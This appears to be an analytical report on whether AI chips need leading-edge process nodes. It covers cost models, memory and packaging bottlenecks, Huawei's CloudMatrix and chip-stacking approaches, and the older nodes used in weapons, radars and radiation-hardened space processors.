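The best-known argument that AI requires new nodes comes from a pair of CSET publications. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, wrote that chips made with state-of-the-art technology were at least ten times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. The figure comes from the model that produced CSET's chip prices for each node, with three years of operating costs added to each price. The accompanying technical report, *AI Chips*, attributed the difference mainly to energy, and concluded that the cost and slowness of older chips made it "virtually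 impossible" to stay at the frontier of AI without state-of-the-art ones.

Khan counted all chips at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so the tenfold gap is between that group and much older chips, not within the group. CSET's model chip cost only 1.4 times as much to buy at 16/12 nm as at 5 nm. TSMC's claims imply that the 16 nm version would use about three times as much power. The total cost at 16 nm would then be at most about three times the cost at 5 nm, whatever the split between purchase and energy.

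Energy dominated the model's costs because the model used the foundry's price for the chip. Private buyers now pay far more for the chip than for its electricity. A 700-watt chip running continuously for three years uses about $1,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is six times the model's foundry price of $238 for a 5 nm chip but only 6 per cent of the $26,000 that customers paid for an H100.

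The foundry price is more relevant for a government that makes its own accelerators and so does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. But it still has to pay for memory and packaging, which have become the largest manufacturing costs. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 per cent of spending on the components of leading AI chips, packaging for 15 per cent and logic dies for 13 per cent.

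CSET was right that frontier training would require enormous amounts of specialised hardware. Its technical report put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million, and costs have since risen far above that. Energy has also become a constraint, though mainly because data centres cannot get enough power quickly. CSET's claim that frontier training is nearly impossible on older chips was too strong if it includes chips one node behind. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that training on H200s, which use the H100's processor with more memory, costs roughly 50 per cent more than on the best American systems. An A100, a full node older, costs under three times as much as a GB200 for the same computing capacity.

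Khan also thought the United States and its allies could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. By the 16 nm definition, this forecast was wrong almost from the start. According to the technical report, a Chinese company had recently gained a small amount of comparable capacity, and SMIC has since made 7 nm-class accelerators for Huawei.

### When memory or packaging limits output

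The scarcest input limits the supply of accelerators, and for most of 2024 and 2025 that input was not logic wafers. The 64,000 B200s in the example run contain about 129,000 large dies. At 29 working dies per wafer, the figure for a mature process in the earlier yield example, they need about 4,400 wafers. Epoch estimates that the world's foundries produced 640,000 wafers at 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025, so the run would use 0.7 per cent of that quarter's output.

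Packaging was the first bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. As TSMC added capacity and American designers chose chips with much more memory, high-bandwidth memory became the tighter limit. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using nearly the entire supply of this memory.

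Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its 3 to 5 nm logic. Phones, computers and network equipment used most of the remaining logic. An accelerator company could get more wafers by outbidding a phone company, but nobody else had a large supply of high-bandwidth memory to give up.

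In 2026, logic wafers and memory became the two tightest constraints on AI chip supply, with packaging "tight but easing", according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025, but since late that year they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's recent TPUs both need those lines, and customers have already booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028. Packaging shortages still affect some companies. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million because of a shortage of CoWoS packaging.

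More logic wafers alone would not solve the problem, because memory is also in short supply. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM, and each new generation of accelerators carries more of it. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and the head of SK Hynix, a leading supplier, has said it could continue until 2030.

Scarcity has also kept older accelerators valuable. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, although newer chips do the same work with less power. Developers who cannot get enough of the newest chips will pay for chips from an older node if these have enough memory and can be connected in the thousands.

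## Can older nodes do the same work through better design or more chips?

Design and packaging account for so much of Nvidia's progress that a developer might hope to do without new nodes. Huawei has shown that a manufacturer one node behind can match the leaders' computing power by using about three times as many dies and two and a half times as much electricity. For manufacturers further behind, the evidence that older nodes can do the same work comes mainly from simulations.

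### The "Defying Moore" model

*Defying Moore* makes the strongest case for older nodes. It sorts the operations in an AI program into three kinds. Compute-heavy operations, such as multiplying large matrices, keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Bandwidth-heavy operations mostly wait for data from memory. Latency-heavy operations use neither resource fully, often because the task is too small to fill the chip. The overall gain from moving a design to a newer node is

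speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Here r_bw, r_c and r_l are the shares of running time that the older chip spends on bandwidth-heavy, compute-heavy and latency-heavy operations, and they add up to 1. s_bw, s_c and s_l are how many times faster the newer chip performs each kind.

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the article uses these values:

- s_bw is 1, because memory sits on separate dies and a 12 nm processor can use the same memory as a 3 nm one.
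- s_c is 14.5, because 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit in the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast.
- s_l is about 2.6, the square root of 6.7, because extra area speeds up these operations only slowly.

A language model spends 26 per cent of its time on bandwidth-heavy operations, 64 per cent on compute-heavy ones and 10 per cent on latency-heavy ones, so

speedup = 1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 / (0.260 + 0.044 + 0.039) = 2.9

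If three node generations each doubled performance, the total speedup would be 8x. The article's figure of 1.45x for 7 nm to 3 nm comes from dividing the calculated speedup from 12 nm to 3 nm (2.9x) by the one from 12 nm to 7 nm (2.0x).

To test the formula, the researchers ran six standard AI workloads and a set of single matrix multiplications on two Nvidia chips, the 12 nm V100 and the 7 nm A100. For BERT, an early language model, the formula predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast, and they measured 2.1. It was less accurate for a recommendation system, predicting 1.8 against a measured 1.2, and it never underestimated the gain. The test used the two chips' actual speeds and memory bandwidths as inputs, so it supports the formula but not the values of 1 and 14.5 that produce the headline result.

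### How the result depends on memory

With memory bandwidth fixed, even an infinitely fast processor would gain only a factor of 3.8 (1/0.26). The next table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 3 nm | As in the article | 2.9 |
| 12 to 3 nm | Time shares measured for BERT on the V100 | 3.2 |
| 12 to 3 nm | Both chips have four times the memory bandwidth | 5.4 |
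| 12 to 3 nm | The 3 nm chip may use no more power than the 12 nm chip | 1.7–2.1 |
| 7 to 3 nm | As in the article | 1.45 |
| 7 to 3 nm | Time shares measured for BERT on the A100 | 2.5 |

Faster memory makes the node more important. If both chips get four times the bandwidth, they spend less time waiting for data, so the 3 nm chip's advantage in arithmetic matters more. Memory in real accelerators has become much faster. From the A100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose almost 10-fold, while 16-bit speed rose about 13-fold.

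The figure of 1.45 is the least realistic. Dividing one result by the other implies that the 7 nm chip keeps the 12 nm chip's memory and spends about half its time waiting for data. On a real A100, which has faster memory than the V100, BERT spent only 17 per cent of its time on bandwidth-heavy operations. Starting from the time shares measured on the A100 raises the gain to 2.5.

In another respect, the model overstates the newer node's advantage. A chip with 6.7 times as many circuits, each using 0.43 times as much power, would draw 2.9 times as much power even at the old clock speed. If the chip has to stay within the old power limit, arithmetic is only 2.3 times as fast and the overall gain falls to 1.7 times, or to 2.1 times with the larger power saving TSMC claims for 3 nm.

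The gain from a new node is therefore much smaller than the increase in density suggests, and it depends on memory and cooling. A designer at 12 nm can narrow the gap by buying the best memory available, but a rival at 3 nm can buy the same memory and use it better.

### Galileo, a simulated 12 nm accelerator

*Defying Moore* also describes a chip design, Galileo, to test how far specialisation can make up for an older node. A GPU repeatedly moves values in and out of large memories on the chip, and must process many examples at once to use its hardware fully. Galileo is a grid of simple cores, each with its own slice of memory. A small controller beside each core sends data to the other cores that will need it, without waiting for a request, and one message can serve several cores. The design also leaves out the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific programs use and AI does not need.

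The researchers simulated two versions, both at 12 nm. In the table, the die areas of Nvidia's chips come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the other figures come from *Defying Moore*.

| | Galileo G7 | Nvidia A100 | Galileo G5 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm family |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 826 | 830 | 814 |
| 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
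| Power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

G7 has about the same peak speed as the A100. Averaged over the six workloads, it trained models 2.2 times as fast and ran finished ones 2.5 times as fast, because it kept more of its circuits busy.

The comparison with the H100 is much closer. To match the H100's peak speed, G5 would need a die larger than a lithography scanner can expose, so its peak was limited to 590 teraflops. G5 was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them. It was slower at training BERT, the test closest to today's language models, because the H100 can switch to 8-bit arithmetic. According to the article, Galileo could adopt 8-bit arithmetic too. But the comparison used the 350-watt H100, which is only about three-quarters as fast as the version that large training clusters use.

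Galileo's speed and power figures come from software models, while the GPU results come from real machines or Nvidia's published tests. A finished chip often falls short of its simulation, and customers would need new software to use Galileo. The study also covers only single chips and leaves out the network that a large training run depends on.

Specialised designs can use newer nodes too, as Google's newest TPU does with a 3 or 2 nm process. The same circuits use about 2.3 times as much power at 12 nm as at 5 nm. By the article's scaling figures, G5 would shrink to about 183 square millimetres at 5 nm and draw about 150 watts, so four copies would fit in the area of the original. Good design can make up for an older node against a less skilled competitor, but an equally skilled competitor with a newer node stays ahead.

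### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

The other approach is to connect more chips. A Huawei deputy chairman argued for it in a speech, Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He accepted that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time" and said Huawei had to build on the nodes it could get.

The CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into a single machine that Huawei calls a supernode. Chips that share a training run constantly exchange results, and they do this fastest inside one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 accelerators in one rack. It uses copper cables, whose signals deteriorate beyond about a metre, according to 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. Huawei uses optical fibre and can spread its system over 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for network switches.

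*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's cluster with Nvidia's GB200 rack. The speed figure for the Nvidia rack comes from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware).

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Computing dies | 768 | 144 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
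| Memory capacity, relative | 3.6 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, relative | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power, relative | 4.1 | 1 |
| Power per operation, relative | 2.5 | 1 |

Each Ascend chip is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it is 1.7 times as fast overall. Tom's Hardware puts the gap in power per operation slightly lower, at 2.3 times.

Most of the Ascend dies in use at the time came from TSMC's 7 nm process, which Huawei accessed through an intermediary, so the comparison is between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm generations. TSMC's claims for that step imply a 1.4-fold difference in power per operation. The rest of the gap must come from chip design, older memory and the network, which uses 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia designed a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive, power-hungry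 and unreliable.

Huawei's engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the CloudMatrix384's chips and published their measurements in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with published results of 2,172 for an H100 and between 1,850 and 2,325 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Each chip processed the user's text at 5,655 tokens per second, compared with 6,288 for the H100.

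On this task, a 7 nm Ascend did about 90 per cent as much work as an H100, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about three-quarters of the H100's. Fast links between the chips helped. A technique that hides communication delays sped up generation by 35 per cent on H100s but by less than 10 per cent on Huawei's system, which had less delay to hide.

The test is limited because Zuo and colleagues took the Nvidia results from other groups, whose settings differed somewhat, and did not compare their system with the GB200 rack or report power use. They also measured only how well the chips run a trained model. The GB200 has a further advantage there because it can use 4-bit numbers and the Ascend 910C cannot. At 4 bits, the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack reach about 720 petaflops, more than the roughly 580 that Huawei's 384 chips reach at 8 bits.

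### Where cheap electricity makes the trade acceptable

The extra electricity costs much less than the chips. If the Nvidia rack draws 140 kilowatts in total, Huawei's technology would need about 350 kilowatts for the same computing. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional 210 kilowatts cost about $150,000 a year, or $600,000 over four years. The Nvidia rack's 72 chips cost about $2.7 million at the prices Epoch AI estimates. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia's chips, or who can get Huawei's at a sufficient discount, can accept the extra electricity cost, especially where power is cheaper than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

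Getting enough power to one place may be harder than paying for it. The earlier example run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 480 Huawei CloudMatrix systems drawing 280 megawatts, or 800 Nvidia racks drawing 110 megawatts. A data centre that has to wait years for a larger grid connection could therefore do only two-fifths as much training with Huawei's systems as with Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues argue that the supply of chips, not power, limits Chinese AI, because China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire United States grid contains.

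### Where chip supply stops it

Making up for older nodes with more chips requires a large chip supply, which extra electricity cannot replace. For the same 16-bit speed, Huawei's system needs 3.2 times as many computing dies as Nvidia's and 2.2 times as much high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce even for American companies. A country that falls behind in process nodes therefore needs more wafers than its competitors but usually has fewer.

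Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026). A thousand of them have a combined 16-bit speed of 300 exaflops, only about a fifth of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre, and Huawei's systems are spread among many customers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has conceded that it cannot meet demand. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist interviewed in *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), warned that innovative chip design "alone is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up".

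### Networking, reliability and software

More chips also mean more communication and more breakdowns. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, the example run would stop about every 50 minutes on 58,000 GB200s and every 16 minutes on 185,000 Ascends. Engineers can save the model's state frequently and keep spare chips ready, but both use computing capacity.

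Huawei estimates that communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers. It has given two figures for the gain from using supernodes instead. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports a simulation in which utilisation rose 2.75-fold with supernodes of about 4,000 chips. 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (2026) reports a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, or 1.75-fold. The smaller figure is easier to believe, because if communication takes 40 per cent of the time, eliminating it would speed up training only 1.67-fold (1/0.6). A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take 64 per cent.

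Huawei's plans for larger systems have changed since 2025. Xu announced the Atlas 950 for late 2026, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and an 8-bit speed of 8 exaflops. He said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system, but it would need 56.8 times as many processors. 陶 reports that the machine Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips and reached 1 exaflop. In the same format, 72 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators reach 1.26 exaflops. A Rubin is thus 17.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 at 8 bits, whereas a GB200 was about three times as fast as the 910C.

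By September 2026 the Atlas 950 was in commercial use, and Huawei had moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The supernode announced for this chip has 4,096 accelerators and a speed of 8 exaflops, down from 15,488 accelerators and 30 exaflops in the 2025 plan. Its optical units are right beside the processors. According to 财经网, 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional transceivers (TechNode gives 40,000) and save more than 550 kilowatts. The saving, about 134 watts per accelerator, indicates how much power a large optical network uses.

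Software is another obstacle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* regards the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as the GPU's decisive advantage, because switching away from it is costly. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, works with the common AI frameworks, and Huawei has opened its code to outside developers, who by September 2026 outnumbered its own. But Zuo and colleagues got their results with software they had tuned for one model on one machine. A company with many models would have to repeat much of that work or accept slower performance.

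### Stacking as a substitute for shrinking

A manufacturer that cannot shrink its transistors can stack them. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, set out this approach in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). The paper proposes measuring progress by how quickly signals travel through a system, and treating smaller transistors as only one way to speed them up.

Huawei's method, LogicFolding, divides a circuit between two wafers and bonds them, with vertical connections 1.5 micrometres apart. Signals that would otherwise cross the chip can take a short vertical route, which saves energy. *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026) gives Huawei's measurements for two phone processors built on the same process, one flat and one folded. At equal performance, the folded chip's fastest cores used 41 per cent less power. Their top clock speed was 13 per cent higher, and the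 chip's density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

The power saving is larger than the 30 per cent that TSMC offers with a new node, although it applies only to certain cores and some of it may come from other design changes. Huawei calculates density as 2 / (gate pitch × cell height), which gives higher figures than the usual method. The formula would put Intel's old 10 nm process at 136 million transistors per square millimetre instead of the usual 100 million. At the same ratio, the folded chip's density converts to about 175 million, more than TSMC's 5 nm process but far less than the 313 million of its 2 nm process. KrASIA's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law* reports that Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. The paper's own forecast of 400 million by 2035 converts to about 295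 million, slightly below TSMC's 2 nm process today.

Stacking also does nothing to relieve a shortage of wafers, because the manufacturer gets a better chip by using two wafers instead of one. If both layers cover the whole chip, 238 million transistors per square millimetre of chip amount to only 119 million per square millimetre of processed silicon, fewer than in the flat version.

Heat is harder to remove from a stack, because one layer covers the other. Huawei avoided folding the circuits that use the most power. Even so, power per square millimetre fell by only 5.6 per cent, since the smaller chip concentrated the remaining heat. He Tingbo defended the approach in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), which attributes most of a chip's energy use to moving data and presents temperature measurements from the phone processor. But a phone chip uses a few watts and a large accelerator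 uses hundreds, so these measurements are weak evidence of whether Huawei could fold an Ascend.

Designers can also stack memory directly on an older logic chip to bring data closer to the arithmetic circuits. This is more promising for running models than for training them. By the *Defying Moore* formula, a 12 nm chip with four times the memory bandwidth would train a language model only 1.24 times as fast, because most of the training time goes on arithmetic. Generating text depends much more on memory, and if 80 per cent of the time went on bandwidth-heavy operations, the same change would make it 2.5 times as fast.

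Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argues that customers should judge a system by its performance and ignore the node. *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) reports his belief that multiple patterning and stacking already let Chinese logic chips perform like 7 nm and 5 nm products. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but CloudMatrix supports the general point. However, Xie acknowledges that the time and cost of multiple patterning make it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume production. Frontier training requires high volume. The example run alone would use about 370,000 Ascend dies, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably nearly ten times bigger.

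## Which nodes do weapons, radars and satellites use?

Most chips in fielded weapons come from nodes well above 16/14 nm. Bean and Kuehn write in *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* that many are older than the chips in an 8-bit Nintendo console. Weapons use these older nodes because a missile or aircraft programme may need only a few thousand of each chip, and may need them for decades. Training a frontier AI model, by contrast, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of identical chips from recent nodes.

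### A weapon's chips by function

The table gives rough ranges of typical nodes for each kind of chip, because manufacturers seldom publish the node of a particular military part.

| Function | Typical chips | Typical node | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Motion sensors, analogue-to-digital converters, microcontrollers | 40 nm and older | Navigation unit of Russia's Iskander-M missile |
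| Signal processing | Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), signal processors | 130 to 16 nm | F-35 fighter |
| Radio and radar front end | Gallium nitride and gallium arsenide amplifiers | Not on the logic scale | Radars and jammers |
| Power | Voltage converters, power transistors | Not on the logic scale | Russia's Geran-5 drone |
| Secure communications | Custom encryption chips | Newest node available from a trusted factory | US military radios |

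An inertial navigation unit measures a missile's acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from them, without any outside signal. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports that the chips in the Iskander-M's unit process signals, convert sensor readings to digital form, isolate circuits from each other, manage power and store data. Updating the position 1,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations each time, takes only a million operations per second, which 1980s processors could manage.

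Accuracy depends much more on the sensors and converters. If the measured acceleration is off by a constant amount, the error in position is

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 45 metres after 300 seconds of flight. A faster processor can't remove this error without a way to detect it.

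A missile can correct this drift by comparing its surroundings with a stored map or picture. The American Tomahawk cruise missile has matched camera images of the ground since 1986, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Intel made its most advanced processor at that time, which had 275,000 transistors, on a 1,500 nm process.

Signal processing benefits more from newer nodes, because a radar or jammer has to analyse large amounts of data at once. Bean and Kuehn report that the F-35 uses hundreds of chips and that the Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC are among the main manufacturers. Some are FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA is slower and uses more power than a chip designed for one task, but its maker sells the same part to many customers, so a weapon programme can use a fairly recent node without paying for its own masks.

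Secure communications have the strongest documented case for advanced logic. The Pentagon argued in a budget request, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support* (2014), that one generation of improvement in encryption chips could bring a significant military advantage. The request sought money for a programme that supplies such chips, so the Pentagon had reason to stress the need. *DoD Microelectronics Overview* (Shenoy, 2022), a presentation by the Pentagon's head of microelectronics, defines "state of the art" generously, as silicon logic at 22 nm or below, which Intel had reached in 2011.

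### Why gallium nitride has its own scale

A radar amplifier has to turn a weak high-frequency signal into a powerful one. Its output power is limited by voltage times current, so a transistor that withstands a higher voltage can deliver more power. Gallium nitride withstands an electric field about ten times as strong as silicon can. Its radio transistors commonly run at 28 to 50 volts, whereas those in a modern processor run at less than 1 volt. For each millimetre of gate width, a gallium nitride transistor delivers roughly 5 to 10 watts, compared with about 1 watt for gallium arsenide, the material used in most earlier military radars.

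The nanometre figures for gallium nitride processes still measure the length of the gate. Shenoy lists planned Pentagon demonstrations at 40, 90, 140 and 150 nm. A 150 nm gallium nitride amplifier can be a modern product, even though 150 nm logic technology dates from about 2000. A shorter gate lets the transistor work at higher frequencies but reduces the voltage it can withstand, so designers choose the gate length to suit the frequency. A gate of 150 nm or more works well for a radar at 10 gigahertz, while 40 nm is better for signals far above 30 gigahertz.

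The gain in radar range is smaller than the gain in power. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance:

maximum range ∝ power^(1/4)

Five times the power therefore extends the range by a factor of 1.5, if everything else stays the same and the radar can be cooled. The designer can instead keep the old range and build a smaller radar.

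A rule based on logic nodes doesn't cover these amplifiers, so export controls restrict them by frequency and output power. Their supply chain also has a different weak point, because they need gallium and China controls 98 per cent of the world's supply, according to the Eisenhower School's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025), a study by students at the US National Defense University. Newer lithography machines would not reduce that dependence.

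### Why fielded weapons keep old chips

The Eisenhower School reports that commercial chips typically stay on sale for five to seven years, while military platforms often need the same parts for more than twenty. Development is also slow, and the study cites a 2018 Pentagon review which found that 70 per cent of the electronic devices the department bought were outdated before the systems using them entered service.

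Replacing an old chip with a better one is rarely simple, because the new chip may need a different voltage or respond faster than the surrounding circuits were designed to handle. Engineers then have to redesign the circuit board, test it under heat, cold and vibration, and check the software again. For a missile or aircraft, they may also have to repeat flight tests. If the old chip does its job, this work brings little military benefit.

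Small orders make the problem worse. The best-known figure for the military's share of the chip market, less than 0.1 per cent, comes from the same 2014 budget request. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) gives a figure about ten times higher for purchases by all the world's governments, including their armed forces: 1.0 per cent of the $630.5 billion market in 2024. In 2025 government demand grew by 15 per cent and the whole market by 26.2 per cent, according to the industry body WSTS's annual count, *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* (2026). The government share therefore fell to about 0.9 per cent.

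Other estimates use different definitions. Bean and Kuehn cite a range of $6.84 billion to $25 billion for military and aerospace chips in 2023, or 1.3 to 4.7 per cent of the market. The 2014 document may have counted only chips the Pentagon bought directly, excluding those in equipment it bought from contractors. About 1 per cent is a better current figure, which is still too small to influence what foundries build.

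Small orders also make newer nodes expensive. In the earlier 5 nm example, the extra mask cost would add $2,000 per chip for a missile programme that needs only 5,000 chips. Customers can share a set of masks by putting their designs on the same wafer. The National Academies recommend this for small military orders, but each customer must still pay for its own design.

Security rules narrow the choice of nodes further. The Pentagon accredits factories to make sensitive chips under controlled conditions, but GlobalFoundries, the only large foundry in the scheme, makes nothing more advanced than 12 nm. The Eisenhower School says the scheme covers 2 per cent of the chips the Pentagon buys. The rest are mostly commercial parts, which are exempt from the trusted-sourcing rules.

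### Remaking obsolete parts

The US military can have an old chip remade when nobody sells it any more. *Program solves the microcircuit obsolescence puzzle* (Hauck, 2024) describes the Generalized Emulation of Microcircuits programme, which the Pentagon started in 1987. The programme copies the function of military chips from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. The research institute SRI International makes the copies in a small factory in Princeton, New Jersey.

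Staff first look for a company that still makes the part. If they find none, engineers study the surviving documents, measure the original chip's electrical behaviour, then strip it layer by layer and photograph its circuits. They pick a suitable wafer from a stock of wafers that already have transistors, and add metal wiring to connect the transistors into the required circuit. Since only the wiring is new, the factory can make economical batches of 50 chips, or even a single one. The replacement has the same shape, connections and performance as the original and fits the old circuit board.

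Emulating a part can take up to 48 weeks, but redesigning the equipment would cost about $1 million per circuit card. The programme has supplied more than 175,000 parts for over 560 weapon systems, including 26,310 for the Aegis air-defence system on American warships. One of its chips is used in about 30 systems, including the F-15 and F-22 fighters and the Trident nuclear missile.

These quantities are tiny by commercial standards. Even if every part were as large as a phone processor, 175,000 of them would fit on about 320 wafers, which a factory making 50,000 wafers a month produces in less than five hours.

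The Pentagon also runs its own chip factory at the Defense Microelectronics Activity. It buys licences for processes that commercial foundries are abandoning and keeps them running as long as weapons need them. Commercial companies may bid for each order first. The 2014 budget request lists the F-35, the F-22 and the AMRAAM air-to-air missile among the programmes it has helped, so even fairly new weapons depend on old processes.

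### What radiation does to a chip

Satellites and nuclear missiles need chips that withstand radiation. Radiation causes two main kinds of damage, and transistor size affects each differently.

Total-dose damage builds up over a mission as radiation knocks electrons loose in a transistor's insulating layers. The electrons escape, but some of the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped. This charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on and can make it leak current when it should be off. Engineers measure the dose in rads, where 1 rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. A shielded satellite in low orbit may absorb a few thousand rads over several years, and one in a high orbit tens of thousands.

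Thin insulators suffer less. For a given dose,

voltage shift ∝ insulator thickness²

because a layer half as thick traps about half as much charge, and each trapped charge has about half the effect on the gate. Newer transistors have much thinner gate insulators, so this part of the problem has become easier. The thicker insulation between transistors can still trap charge and open paths for leakage.

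A single-event upset happens in an instant. One fast particle passes through the silicon and leaves a trail of electric charge. If a memory cell collects enough of it, the stored bit flips. The charge needed is roughly

critical charge = capacitance × voltage

For example, an old cell with a capacitance of 10 femtofarads at 2.5 volts holds 25 femtocoulombs, or about 156,000 electrons. A modern cell with 0.5 femtofarads at 0.7 volts holds only about 2,200 electrons, so a much weaker particle can flip it.

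The chance that a particle causes an error in any one bit can fall from one node to the next, despite the common claim that small transistors cannot be hardened. A smaller cell is less likely to be hit, and the fin of a FinFET has only a narrow connection to the silicon below, so it collects less of the charge that a particle leaves there. The whole chip may still have more errors, because it has many more bits and one particle can flip several neighbouring cells.

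A particle can also trigger latch-up, an unwanted current path that lasts until the power is turned off and can burn out the chip.

### How engineers harden chips

A manufacturer can change the process to build transistors on a layer of insulator. This technique, called silicon-on-insulator, prevents the usual form of latch-up and reduces the volume of silicon that collects charge. It requires special wafers and a dedicated production line, which few foundries maintain for such a small market.

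A designer can also harden a chip made on an ordinary commercial process. Memory can hold extra bits that let the chip find and correct errors, provided it checks the memory often enough that errors don't accumulate. Critical circuits can exist in three copies, with a voting circuit that accepts the majority answer. If each copy has a small, independent probability p of error, the vote is wrong with a probability of about

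3 × p²

If each of three copies of a circuit has a one-in-a-million chance of being upset, the chance that two are upset at once is about three in a trillion. The copies must be far enough apart that one particle can't upset two of them. They take up three times the area of a single copy, but logic is about 2.9 times as dense at 7 nm as at 16 nm, so three copies at 7 nm need only slightly more area than one at 16 nm.

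Metal shielding reduces the total dose from electrons and slow protons, but it does little against cosmic rays, which are the most energetic particles.

Chips in nuclear missiles must withstand harsher radiation. A nearby nuclear explosion sends a burst through the whole chip at once, so all three copies of a circuit can fail together. Chips built to survive this, which the Pentagon calls "strategic radiation-hardened", usually need changes to the manufacturing process as well as the design.

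### Space processors from 500 nm to 7 nm

| Device | Available from | Node | Performance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD6000 | 1990s | 500 nm | 35 million instructions per second | Spirit and Opportunity Mars rovers |
| RAD750 | 2001 | 250 to 150 nm | About 270 to 400 million | Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, James Webb telescope |
| RAD5545 | Late 2010s | 45 nm | About 5,600 million, on four cores | Military and scientific satellites |
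| AMD XQR Versal | 2023 | 7 nm | Not comparable: processors, FPGA and 400 vector cores | AI and signal processing on satellites |

The first three are hardened processors now sold by the defence company BAE Systems. Speed rose about 160-fold from the RAD6000 to the RAD5545 as the node shrank from 500 to 45 nm. The AMD chip uses TSMC's 7 nm FinFET process and passed AMD's qualification for space in 2022. It is radiation-tolerant rather than fully hardened, so the satellite's designers have to expect and correct upsets. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that FinFETs cannot work reliably in space.

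The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor that first went on sale twenty years earlier. The processor's age was due more to long development times and the value of a proven part than to any physical limit. The mission's helicopter, Ingenuity, navigated with a 28 nm phone processor. A tougher FPGA supervised that processor and could restart it after a fault. NASA accepted more risk with the helicopter because it was an experiment, but it flew 72 times.

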